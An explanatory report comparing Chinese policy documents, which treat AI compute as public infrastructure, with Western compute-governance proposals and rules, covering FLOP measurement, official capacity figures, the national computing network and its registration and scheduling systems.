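# Compute as an object of governance in Chinese policy documents and Western proposals

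## What compute is, how it is measured and why governments can govern it

Compute, short for computing power (in Chinese, *suanli* 算力), is the capacity to carry out calculations, whether a company owns the machines or rents their use as a service. Official Chinese usage also includes networks and data storage, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). Modern artificial intelligence uses a great deal of compute, and governments now write it into their plans, laws and trade rules for different reasons. Chinese national plans treat compute mainly as infrastructure, which the state builds, pools and supplies much as it does electricity. The American and European rules and proposals best known in AI governance more often treat it as a sign that a model may be dangerous, a service whose seller should know the customer, or a good that needs an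 export licence. There are exceptions on both sides. For instance, the United States, Britain and the European Union all pay for public AI computers.

### From chips to data centres

The calculations happen on AI chips, processors that do very many simple multiplications and additions at the same time. Nvidia's GPUs, which descend from graphics chips, are the best known, but Google and the Chinese company Huawei also design their own. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research group Epoch AI, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Each chip needs about a kilowatt of electricity at full load, about as much as a microwave oven.

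One chip is of little use for a large model, so developers link thousands of chips with fast connections to work as a single machine, called a cluster. They house clusters in data centres, which are industrial buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment.

Clusters are used for training and inference. In training, a developer runs enormous amounts of text or other data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. A large training run can occupy a cluster for months. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a user's question. Each answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but users send millions of requests a day. Most compute therefore goes to inference, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

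### Operations and operations per second

The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one multiplication or addition of numbers that may have fractional parts. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip, a cluster or a whole country's computers can calculate, while FLOP alone measures the total calculation a particular job took. The two are easy to confuse, partly because "FLOPS" normally means operations per second and "FLOPs" is the plural of FLOP.

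Time connects the rate to the total:

total operations (FLOP) = capacity (FLOP/s) × time in seconds × utilisation

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required American developers to report models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and owners to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). Utilisation is the share of their nominal speed that chips reach in practice. At full utilisation, a cluster capable of exactly 10^20 operations per second would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

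Both quantities depend on numerical precision, meaning how many bits (zeros and ones) the computer uses to store each number. The common formats listed in Epoch AI's hardware database run from 64-bit floating point (FP64) down to 8-bit whole numbers (INT8). Using fewer bits makes each number less exact, but as a rough rule halving the bits doubles a chip's speed. A capacity figure therefore means little unless its precision is given. The same chips might offer 1 EFLOPS (10^18 operations per second) at 16 bits and about 2 EFLOPS at 8. Rankings of scientific supercomputers traditionally use 64 bits, so their figures are not comparable with either.

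Switching a training run from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic leaves the total number of operations about the same but roughly halves the time the run needs on the same chips. If a legal threshold counts operations and ignores their bit width, a developer using lower-precision arithmetic can therefore reach it with less chip time.

### What 2,185 EFLOPS amounts to

In July 2026 China's industry ministry announced that at the end of June the country had 2,185 EFLOPS of "intelligent compute" (智能算力), the official category for capacity on AI chips. The figure is for 16-bit precision, according to 周 and 唐's report for the state news agency Xinhua, *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (2026). A year earlier it was 788 EFLOPS, also at 16 bits, according to *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) by CAICT, a research institute under the ministry.

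Suppose all those chips worked on a single training run. Together they perform 2.185 × 10^21 operations per second, so they would complete 10^26 operations in about 45,800 seconds, or 12.7 hours. If they reached only 30 per cent of their nominal speed, an illustrative figure, not a measurement, the run would take about 42 hours.

This does not mean that China could train a model of that size every other day, because its chips are of many makes, sit in many buildings and serve many customers, and a large share of them are busy with inference. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that much of the world's AI compute lies outside the leading developers. A developer with 1 per cent of the Chinese stock would need 53 days at full speed, or nearly six months at 30 per cent of full speed. The Chinese headline figure measures how much calculation a country can supply, while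 the American one measures how much went into one model. Converting one to the other requires knowing how many chips were used, for how long and at what share of their full speed.

Alongside the 2,185 EFLOPS, the ministry gave a figure of 71.4 per cent, which Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) translates as a "utilization rate". The Chinese term, 上架率, refers to the share of data-centre rack space that is occupied. It does not measure how heavily the chips are used, so it does not belong in the formula above.

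Official counts also differ. In August 2026 Hu Jianbo, who directs China's National Institute of Data Development, gave a total of 2.4 million PFLOPS (2,400 EFLOPS) for the same date, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). This is about a tenth more than the ministry's number. The difference hardly affects the worked example (11.6 hours instead of 12.7), but it means the third and fourth digits of any such total are not very reliable.

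### Who has it

As of October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 was in the United States and about 10 per cent was in China, including Chinese-made chips. The estimate draws on customs records.

Other published figures for China differ partly because they measure something else. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates how much compute Chinese users can access, including smuggled chips and chips rented in foreign data centres. Its estimate is 2.8 million "H100-equivalents", a unit that expresses every chip as a multiple of Nvidia's H100, with a wide 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The central estimate is 14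 per cent of a world total of 20 million, which the article rounds to an eighth. It would be 16 per cent of the 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

ChinaTalk's count allows a rough check on the official Chinese total. Excluding chips rented abroad, it comes to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. Global Times reported the National Data Administration's figure for the end of 2025 as 1,590 EFLOPS. An H100 does about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the official figure equals about 1.6 million H100s if it is also measured at 16 bits. The dates and definitions do not match exactly, but the two numbers are close enough to suggest that the official total is not wildly inflated.

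### Why compute is governable

The paper by Sastry and colleagues is an early and unusually full statement of a view now common among Western AI governance researchers. Its nineteen authors came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere. They wrote as researchers and disagreed about which of the policies they describe would be desirable.

They start from the premise that AI has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. A government that tries to recall them usually fails, as the United States did when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Compute comes from physical machines, which they argue makes it governable. They name four properties, each of which has held up only in part.

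Compute is *detectable* because a large AI cluster contains tens of thousands of chips, draws as much power as tens of thousands of American homes and sits in a building that can cover several football fields. An owner might still hide one underground or inside another industrial site, and a satellite picture of a data centre does not reveal what runs there. ChinaTalk's wide range also suggests that finding large buildings is much easier than counting a whole country's chips.

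Compute is *excludable*. Only one user can occupy a chip at a time, and whoever holds the chip can cut a user off. A cloud company can do this by closing an account, but it is harder for a state to keep chips from crossing borders. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, and the median estimate would be roughly a third of the country's compute.

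It is also *quantifiable*, since officials can count chips and read their specifications, but they must decide which specification to use. Nvidia's H20 chip, designed for the Chinese market under American export rules, has about 15 per cent of the arithmetic speed of the H200 from the same period. However, it moves data to and from memory so quickly that ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at inference. The gap between arithmetic speed and usefulness is growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for "agentic" inference, in which models carry out tasks of many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. FLOP/s is becoming a poor guide to what a cluster can run, though it is still a fair guide to what it can train.

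The last property is that the *supply chain is concentrated*. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. A government that can influence either company can influence everyone downstream. Huawei, however, now makes its chips through a separate supply chain, and accounted for roughly 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025. Sastry and colleagues had already noted the concern that export controls might speed up this kind of independence.

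All four rest on the premise that models improve as developers spend more compute on training. That premise has become more complicated since 2024. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms but said compute is still an important foundation of AI research. This makes the total compute used in a single training run a weaker indicator of what a model can do. It weakens the case for governing chips and clusters much less, because companies still need huge numbers of them for research and inference.

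Sastry and colleagues describe three ways governments can use their control over compute. *Visibility* means knowing who is building what, for example through mandatory reports on large training runs or an international registry of chips. *Allocation* means changing who gets compute, and so which systems get built, where and how fast. *Enforcement* includes blocking forbidden uses, for instance with chips that cannot connect into very large clusters or that need several parties' consent before a risky training run. Sastry and colleagues also warn of risks, including threats to privacy and the concentration of power, and recommend that rules exempt small-scale computing.

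The paper is mainly concerned with dangerous AI, but its vocabulary also applies to other goals, and it counts public spending on computers as a form of compute governance. 周 and 唐 report that China's industry ministry is building an automated system to monitor compute across the country. This system also provides visibility, but into the supply of compute, whereas the American reporting rule was meant to reveal powerful models.

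### Which documents carry weight

A comparison of Chinese and Western texts can easily mislead if it matches a research paper with a government plan, or a plan with a law. The table ranks the main kinds of text in each system from highest to lowest authority.

| Document | Issuer | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | | | |
| Five-year plan | National People's Congress approves it | Sets goals for ministries and provinces | 15th plan, 2026–2030 |
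| State Council opinion | China's cabinet | Instructs ministries and local governments | "AI+" opinion, August 2025 |
| Ministry action plan | One or more ministries or agencies | Sets targets and deadlines, usually without penalties | Digital China action plan, 2025 |
| Standard | Standards bodies | Mostly voluntary, sometimes mandatory | Technical norms for data centres |
| Scholars' draft | Academics | None | Draft AI laws |
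| **United States and Europe** | | | |
| Statute | Legislatures | Binds companies directly | EU AI Act; California's SB 53 |
| Executive order | US president | Binds federal agencies; a successor can revoke it | Order 14110, revoked in 2025 |
| Agency rule | Agencies with power from a statute | Binds companies | US chip export controls, October 2022 |
| Research proposal | Academics, think tanks | None | Sastry and colleagues |

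China also has statutes, which outrank ministry plans, but most of the Chinese documents that set figures for compute are plans. A high-ranking document does not necessarily set precise duties. A five-year plan, for example, may give compute a few lines, which ministries then turn into targets.

Four Chinese bodies recur in these texts. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the main economic planner, drafts the five-year plans and oversees the National Data Administration, which was set up in 2023 and now has a leading part in the national computing network. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates telecommunications and industry, and it announced the 2,185 EFLOPS figure. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and data security, and its rules for AI services bind companies directly. TC260, a national standards committee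 for cybersecurity, drafts technical standards that regulators can rely on.

The most important US agency for chips is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce. It decides which chips need a licence for export, and to which buyers, but is not responsible for supplying compute domestically. In China, a separate body, the Ministry of Commerce, handles export controls.

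## China's national computing network: compute as public infrastructure

China is linking data centres across the country into a national integrated computing power network (全国一体化算力网), so that a hospital or start-up in one province can run its calculations on machines in another. Officials and state media usually explain the project by comparing it with older utilities. *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026), for instance, likens compute to water conservancy in the agricultural era and electricity in the industrial era.

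The comparison between compute and electricity is only partly right. Electricity generated in Inner Mongolia can be used in Beijing, but a chip in Inner Mongolia stays where it is. According to People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026), the network carries data and tasks to places with spare machines. Remote surgery cannot tolerate delay, but training a large model or rendering a film can. Demand for compute is concentrated in eastern China, where building is expensive, while the west has abundant wind and solar power but fewer customers. The planners' basic idea is to send jobs that can tolerate delay to the west.

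### From eight hubs to the "six networks"

In May 2021 the NDRC and three other agencies designated eight hub nodes for large data-centre clusters. Four are in areas of high demand: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Greater Bay Area around Guangdong and Hong Kong, and Chengdu-Chongqing. The other four, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia, are poorer and further from most users. In February 2022 the agencies approved ten clusters inside these hubs and launched the project as "East Data, West Computing" (东数西算). The name resembles that of an older programme, "West-to-East Power Transmission" (西电东送).

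The city of Qingyang in Gansu is an example of how designation can expand computing capacity. It had no large server halls when planners chose it in 2021. By the end of 2025, People's Daily reports, its capacity had passed 110 EFLOPS, and local plans for 2026 included 22 more data-centre buildings.

In October 2023, the Action Plan led by MIIT defined compute and set national targets for 2025. In December, the NDRC, the new National Data Administration and three other bodies issued Implementation Opinions, known by their number, 1779, which made the network itself the goal. Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023) reports the main target, which was for the hubs to account for more than 60 per cent of the country's new compute by the end of 2025. By the end of March 2026, they held over 80 per cent of all intelligent compute, according to People's Daily.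 The percentages are not directly comparable, because the target covered new compute of every kind, but they suggest that the planners succeeded in steering construction towards the hubs.

In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" opinions, which are mainly about spreading AI through industry, science and public services. It treated compute as a support for that campaign and told ministries to improve the national network and make intelligent compute cheap and easy to use. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026, has the same order of priorities. Its chapter on compute, as translated in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, is about the "efficient supply" of computing power, algorithms and data. The government promises to expand the hub clusters, study whether to build "ultra-large-scale" AI clusters, encourage compute leasing and reduce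 costs for small companies. A later chapter on regional development, in the Chinese text of NPC Observer's *15th Five Year Plan Draft* (2026), lists West-to-East Power Transmission and East Data, West Computing side by side as major cross-regional projects.

On 28 April 2026 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, called for stronger planning and construction of six networks: water, new-type power grids, computing power, next-generation communications, underground urban pipelines and logistics (SMM, *CPC Central Committee Meeting Focuses on Economic Work, Infrastructure, and AI+ Initiative*, 2026). A Politburo decision is not a law, but ministries treat it as an instruction. Earlier plans had already described compute as infrastructure, and this decision put it in the same investment programme as water and urban pipelines.

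The NDRC set up a coordination mechanism for the six networks in August, bringing in grid operators, telecoms companies and suppliers of compute. Caixin Global's *China's Next Infrastructure Push Is Bigger and More Complicated* (2026) puts the projected investment at 25 trillion yuan ($3.7 trillion) over five years. The share for compute is unclear. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) gives more than 6 trillion yuan for water, more than 5 trillion for the power grid and about 5 trillion for pipelines, but no figure for the computing network. If these sums are on the same basis, no more than about 9 trillion remains for compute, communications and logistics together. The computing network is therefore probably a smaller investment than the water network, despite its prominence in speeches.

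### The 2023 definition and its formula

MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (October 2023) is still the clearest official statement of what compute is. Its signatories are MIIT, the CAC, the education ministry, the health commission, the central bank and the commission that manages state-owned companies. Its opening lines define compute as "a new productive force" (新型生产力) that integrates calculation, the carrying capacity of networks and data storage. The phrase comes from Marxist economics, where the productive forces are the labour, tools and materials with which a society produces things. This puts compute in the same class as machinery and gives a government that holds the theory an obvious reason to want more of it.

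The glossary at the back of the plan is narrower. It defines compute as the ability of data-centre servers to process data and output a result, and gives a formula:

total compute = general-purpose compute + intelligent compute + supercomputing

General-purpose compute comes from ordinary processors (CPUs), such as those that run payment systems and websites. Intelligent compute comes from GPUs and other AI chips. Supercomputing capacity comes from the large scientific machines that model weather or nuclear physics.

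The definition includes network and storage, so the same policy covers cables and disks as well as chips, but the formula that produces the headline number does not count them. Network and storage have their own targets, including 1,800 exabytes of storage by 2025 and a maximum delay between hub clusters of one and a half times the theoretical minimum.

The formula also adds quantities that may not be in the same unit, because the glossary does not fix a numerical precision. Suppose a province has a supercomputer that performs 0.1 EFLOPS at 64 bits and an AI cluster that performs 1 EFLOPS at 16 bits. Adding these figures directly gives 1.1 EFLOPS. But halving the bits roughly doubles the speed, so the supercomputer would perform about 0.4 EFLOPS at 16 bits, for a total of 1.4. The glossary allows either total, so a province could appear to have over a quarter more compute by converting to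 16 bits first.

One comparison suggests that the ministries were counting at 32 bits. They wrote that 1 EFLOPS is roughly equal to five Tianhe-2A supercomputers. That Chinese machine has a peak speed of about 0.1 EFLOPS at 64 bits, so five of them make only half an EFLOPS at that precision, but about 1 EFLOPS at 32 bits.

### Targets and results

The Action Plan set a target of 300 EFLOPS of total compute by 2025, with intelligent compute making up 35 per cent. Its interim targets were 220 EFLOPS and 25 per cent for 2023, and 260 EFLOPS and 30 per cent for 2024. Multiplying the total by the percentage for each year gives the planned amount of intelligent compute, which the table compares with official figures published since.

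| Date | Intelligent compute planned (EFLOPS) | Intelligent compute reported (EFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 55 | |
| End of 2024 | 78 | |
| June 2025 | | 788 |
| End of 2025 | 105 | 1,590 |
| March 2026 | | 1,880 |
| June 2026 | | 2,185 |
| September 2026 | | 2,592 |
| 2030 | 9,800 | |

The figure for March 2026 comes from CGTN and the one for September from Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026). By the reported figures, China had fifteen times as much intelligent compute at the end of 2025 as the ministries had planned two years earlier. Part of this gap comes from units. The ministry's recent figures are measured at 16-bit precision. If the old targets were at 32 bits, halving the reported number makes the two comparable, and it is still more than seven times the target.

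The ministries wrote the plan less than a year after ChatGPT's release and evidently did not foresee how quickly demand for AI chips would grow. China exceeded the target sevenfold, so the target can hardly have guided anyone's construction decisions. It worked as a floor, and the plan did not penalise any province or company for building too much.

The next target is also less demanding than it looks. MIIT's five-year plan for the information and communications sector aims for 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent compute by 2030, according to the Henan government's *China releases 5-year development plan for information, communications sector* (2026). Reaching it would take growth of about 37 per cent a year from September 2026, whereas reported capacity grew by 146 per cent in the year to that month. At that pace China would reach the target in the spring of 2028, although shortages of chips or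 power could slow growth well before then.

Liu Wenqiang, vice president of the China Center for Information Industry Development, expects a similar total by 2030, close to 10,000 EFLOPS. He told a conference in November 2026 that inference would account for 85 per cent of intelligent compute by then. This fits a policy of valuing compute for the services it provides to hospitals, factories and schools. Training, which worries Western advocates of compute thresholds, would use a small part of the network.

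### What the infrastructure framing implies

A policy that treats compute as infrastructure aims to supply enough of it, where it is needed, at an affordable price. CGTN reports that China's daily use of tokens, the short pieces of text that AI models read and write, has grown more than a thousandfold in two years to over 140 trillion, but says uneven development between regions remains a difficulty. In April 2026 MIIT launched a plan to help small companies get compute through what it calls "computing power banks" and "computing power supermarkets" (The Manila Times' *MIIT launches plan to boost computing power for SMEs, drive intelligent transformation* (2026)).

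China's finance system also treats compute as infrastructure. In the 2023 Action Plan, the ministries encouraged compute projects to raise money through infrastructure investment trusts, which let investors buy shares in property that earns a steady income. The first such trust for compute facilities came to market in 2025. The National Development and Reform Commission's *关于2025年国民经济和社会发展计划执行情况与2026年国民经济和社会发展计划草案的报告* (2026) mentions it alongside the first trusts for town heating, farmers' markets and specialised warehouses.

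The American Executive Order 14110, issued the same month, treated very large clusters as a possible risk. Under it, a company that built a cluster in 2024 would have had to report it if its capacity reached 10^20 operations per second, which equals about 100,000 chips of the Nvidia H100 class at 16 bits. In China, building a cluster of that size would have helped a ministry meet its target. Xinhua's September figures include 52 Chinese facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each, which the report presents as evidence of progress.

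The Action Plan's chapter on security is about protecting the facilities and their data from network attacks, data leaks, power failures and dependence on foreign components. The ministries do not discuss whether a model trained on this compute could itself be dangerous. Other Chinese documents do address that question, mostly without using compute to measure the danger.

These texts have always qualified the idea that more compute is better. In the 2023 plan, the ministries told local governments to scrutinise new projects more closely where less than half of the data-centre rack space was occupied. Local officials were building data centres to meet digitalisation targets without much regard for demand.

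In *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a DigiChina forum of China specialists, Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the consultancy Trivium China, argues that getting more work out of existing chips has become a central concern for the state. She reads the new plan as a response to American export controls, which keep China from buying all the advanced chips it wants. The national network is to send work to underused data centres, central planners are taking back control over where local governments build, and companies and agencies are to move from their own small server rooms to large public clouds, which run chips more efficiently. About 28 per cent of Chinese computing takes place in the cloud, against roughly 60 per cent in the United States, according to the CAICT data she cites. She explains that officials can reorganise infrastructure directly but can do little to speed up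 the development of better chips, which is now an engineering problem.

In the same forum, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute stresses security. The previous five-year plan predates Washington's chip controls of 2022–2025 and treated AI and semiconductors as priorities within a familiar programme of modernisation. The new plan, he writes, is much more explicit about breaking bottlenecks and controlling critical technologies. The compute section supports his reading, since it includes an "independent, controllable" system of hardware and software. Chinese policy documents use that phrase for technology that foreigners cannot cut off.

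Both readings are more persuasive about what the policy emphasizes than about what is new in it. The October 2023 Action Plan already included shared scheduling, domestically made components and the rule on half-empty data centres. The first broad American export controls on chips were a year old by then, so they may explain that plan too. But the name East Data, West Computing and the aim of matching western supply with eastern demand are both older than the controls.

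The April decision on the six networks adds a motive, economic stimulus, that neither writer discussed, since the forum took place in March. The official account of the Politburo meeting, printed in China Information News (2026), is about the economy, acknowledging that the recovery needs further consolidation and calling for continued efforts to expand domestic demand. Xinhua's *China's massive infrastructure push targets domestic demand, growth stabilization* (2026) presents the six networks as a way to do this. Spending on construction raises demand whether or not anyone uses what is built. To that extent, the stimulus motive conflicts with the efficient use that Schaefer describes, and central planners will have to restrain the same local governments they are urging to invest.

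### Public compute outside China

Other governments also build compute for public use, and some describe it in very similar language. President Biden started the main American programme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), through Executive Order 14110, which also made large training runs reportable. The order directed the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds research, to start a pilot, which opened in January 2024. Federal agencies and companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft contribute computing time, and researchers apply to use it. The pilot continued after President Trump revoked the order a year later, and in 2025 the foundation invited bids to run a permanent operations centre. The programme's funding has stayed modest. A federal task force had recommended $2.6 billion over six years, but the Congress that ended in January 2025 did not pass the bill to make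 the programme permanent. Members reintroduced the bill that spring.

The infrastructure chapter of the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan is mostly about removing obstacles, with faster permits for data centres, chip factories and power plants, and federal land for companies to build on. On the day he released the plan, President Trump signed an order to speed up permits, and the Department of Energy then named four of its own sites for private AI data centres. For start-ups and academics who cannot afford long contracts with cloud companies, the plan proposes a better financial market for compute, with spot and forward trading as for other commodities. MIIT's "banks" and "supermarkets" are meant for customers with the same problem.

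Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, comparing the American and Chinese AI plans in the DigiChina forum, finds that both governments describe AI as a strategic contest, want to speed up its development and support open-source models. In his view they differ most on the role of the state. American officials mainly want to deregulate, while Chinese officials want the state to help create the inputs for AI, including chips, compute networks and a national data market.

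Britain's approach lies somewhere between the two. In its Compute Roadmap of July 2025, the government committed up to £2 billion to public compute and promised to expand its AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers for researchers and small companies, twentyfold by 2030. The largest of these machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened the same month. The government also designated "AI Growth Zones", where data centres get help with planning permission and grid connections. Like China's hubs, these zones are meant to attract construction to chosen regions.

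The British target of 420 "AI exaFLOPs" is not in the same unit as the figure for China's current stock, so the two can't be compared directly, although the British number is a sixth of the Chinese one. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation, and the government credits it with 21 AI exaFLOPs. At 16 bits, those chips perform about 5.4 EFLOPS. The British figure is higher because it assumes lower precision and a technique that skips multiplications by zero. On the Chinese ministry's 16-bit basis, the British target for 2030 would be about 105 EFLOPS, which happens to be the amount of intelligent compute that the 2023 Action Plan implied for all of China.

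The European Union has the largest of these public programmes. In April 2025 the European Commission announced plans to raise €20 billion for up to five AI gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. These would be partnerships with private companies and would add to a network of smaller "AI factories" built around public supercomputers. The Commission had received 76 expressions of interest by June 2025. In January 2026 the member states amended the rules of EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, to let it support gigafactories. If all five used chips as fast as an H100, they would provide about 500 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision. China's reported capacity grew by 407 EFLOPS between June and September 2026. However, newer chips would make the gigafactories several times more powerful, and the Chinese total includes private capacity, while the European figure leaves out other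 private data centres.

Public investment, capacity targets and favoured building zones are therefore not unique to China. The Commission also wants to at least triple the EU's total data-centre capacity, including private facilities, within five to seven years. China differs in how much of the existing capacity the state tries to organise. NAIRR and the British resource share out government-owned or company-donated machines, mostly for research. Chinese planners intend the national network to include commercial data centres as well, and to serve customers of every kind.

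The state also owns many of the companies building the network. China Mobile, which runs data centres in Qingyang and a network platform in Hubei, belongs to the central government, and the commission that supervises such companies signed the 2023 Action Plan. Private companies also play a large part. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) reports that twenty of China's thirty leading private computing companies have set up in Inner Mongolia, with a combined investment of more than 200 billion yuan. The five-year plan provides for "market-oriented construction and operation". Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling platform, told People's Daily that it was still an open question whether the country needs a single authority to direct all this capacity, and how the participants should share the proceeds.

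## How China registers and schedules compute

The operators of the national network need to know where machines are, what chips they contain and whether they are free before they can send a job to another province. This information has been patchy because regions and companies built their data centres separately and to different standards. Chinese commentators call the result "compute islands" (算力孤岛), as in the newspaper feature *织就算力一张网* (2026).

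Pooling should raise the use of existing machines, though estimates of the gain vary. In the same feature, Cao Zhiguang, a vice-president at a subsidiary of the computer maker Sugon, says scheduling has raised use across the network from under 50 per cent to full load, a surprising claim that comes from a supplier. Huanqiu reports a more modest gain for the National Supercomputing Internet, with use of its more than thirty linked centres rising by 40 per cent on average in 2024.

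### From registration to rental

MIIT set out the scheme in its May 2025 *Action Plan for Computing Power Interconnection* (算力互联互通行动计划). The ministry wanted a fairly complete set of standards, identifiers and rules by 2026, along with platforms linking the "public compute" of the country's leading suppliers. It wants nearly all public compute connected in a standard way by 2028.

The plan does not define "public compute". MIIT applies the term to the capacity of leading companies, so it probably means compute that an owner offers to outside customers, whether or not the owner is a state body. If so, a cluster that a company keeps for its own models falls outside the plan.

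Each resource in the scheme gets an identifier that records its owner, industry, location, type and specification. In its 2026 report on intelligent compute services, CAICT compares this identifier to a web address and calls it a C-URL. A gateway at the supplier's end translates between the supplier's software and the common system. For example, a customer in Shanghai could find and use a cluster of 1,000 Huawei chips offered by a telecoms company in Gansu.

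The national construction plan for the platforms, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案* (2026), gives the order of events:

1. A supplier registers at the service centre of its regional node. The node issues an identifier, files it with the national node and adds it to a regional library.
2. Cloud companies and other resellers register too, which entitles them to resell and schedule other owners' compute.
3. The node connects to the supplier's machines through a standard interface.
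4. A customer submits a request, and the service centre looks up suitable machines and the network routes to them.
5. The node collects data on the suppliers, the platforms, the scheduling and the applications, and reports it to the national node.

Companies build the commercial parts of a regional node. The provincial communications administrations, which answer to MIIT, build the identifier and monitoring systems as regulators, so the state keeps the register even where companies run the marketplace.

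Officials call the structure "1+M+N": one national node, M regional nodes and N industry nodes. MIIT invited applications in a February notice, according to Securities Daily (李万晨曦, 2026). In March Shanghai issued its own call for industry nodes, which allowed one node per industry in principle and required the company building it to have at least 50 million yuan in registered capital. By September MIIT had named the first 17 provincial-level nodes, according to *Guizhou named among first national computing power interconnection hubs* (2026). The local branches of three state telecoms companies will run Guizhou's node together with the provincial power grid.

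Customers can rent by the "card-hour" (卡时), which is one AI chip for one hour. CAICT reports that in Hubei they can also submit a whole job and tell the platform whether to prioritise cost, speed, security, low network delay or green electricity. 李万晨曦 puts the use of public intelligent compute services at 1.407 billion card-hours as of December 2025. If that figure covers one year, it equals about 160,000 chips running around the clock, a small part of the national stock.

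In June 2026 Shanghai's data bureau and communications administration published a call for suppliers to apply as "compute ecosystem partners". Applicants must connect to the city's platforms, report the type and scale of their compute, and provide a stable service to users in Shanghai, normally for at least a year. In return the city offers introductions to customers and, for some, money or favourable policies. The duty to report applies only to suppliers that join, not to every owner of chips in the city. There is some pressure to join, however, as CAICT describes Shanghai as using strict supervision of operational security to bring data centres into the system.

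A separate group, the national data standards committee TC609, writes the technical standards for the national network. In June 2025 it released seven drafts for comment, on subjects including network connection, resource management and billing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Standardisation Technical Committee technical requirements for national integrated computing power* (2025). In January 2026 it began twelve national standards projects, including one on the interfaces that monitoring systems use. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, warns in *China’s National Integrated Computing Network Framework Takes Shape with Draft Standards* (2026) that European companies will need to comply to enter the market. This may overstate the legal position, because the letter Z in all twelve project numbers marks them as guidance documents. A buyer can still make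 them binding by writing them into a contract.

In its own draft guideline of October 2025, MIIT plans more than 50 compute standards by 2027, according to SESEC (2025). One of the guideline's nine groups covers interconnection through identifiers.

### Three systems and their coverage

Chinese reports often run together three systems that overlap but have different purposes.

| System | Run or led by | Main purpose | Coverage |
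|---|---|---|---|
| Interconnection nodes | MIIT and its provincial administrations | Identify, match and rent out compute | Over 100 EFLOPS (April 2026) |
| Monitoring and scheduling test platform | Pengcheng Laboratory, Shenzhen | Show the state of the national network | 1,370 EFLOPS (June 2026) |
| China Computing Power Platform | MIIT | Automated statistics from provinces and large companies | Goal: all 31 provincial-level regions of the mainland by the end of 2026 |

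The often-quoted national share comes from the Shenzhen platform, which covers about 72 per cent of China's intelligent compute according to *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026). That percentage implies a national total of about 1,900 EFLOPS, close to the official figure for the end of March. By the end of September the total had reached 2,592 EFLOPS. The platform's share has therefore fallen unless the laboratory connected new data centres as fast as companies built them. If it connected none, the share would be 53 per cent.

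The platform's coverage has gaps even in the areas planners care about most. It includes the ten clusters of the eight hubs and some centres elsewhere. Since the hubs hold more than 80 per cent of intelligent compute, at least a tenth of their capacity must be missing from the platform.

The interconnection system, through which customers can search for and rent machines, is much smaller. Its capacity of roughly 100 EFLOPS was about 5 per cent of the national stock in the spring of 2026. The Shenzhen figure, by contrast, covers capacity that officials can monitor. CAICT's account of Sichuan shows how large the gap between monitored and rentable capacity can be. China Mobile first assigned identifiers to 540 PFLOPS of its capacity in the province, or about half an EFLOPS, and installed gateways so that the provincial platform could monitor it. The company then gave the platform deeper access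 to part of its cloud, which lets the platform start and cancel rentals. After that it opened a joint online shop, which had sold to a little over ten customers.

When the Shenzhen platform covered 72 per cent of intelligent compute, it left out about 510 EFLOPS, equivalent to roughly half a million Nvidia H100 chips. Wang and Wu do not identify the owners. Some of this compute probably belongs to companies that use their clusters only for their own models and so have nothing to sell through a national marketplace. Owners of smuggled Nvidia chips also have reason to stay off the platform. None of the three systems includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which ChinaTalk estimates at about a million H100-equivalents.

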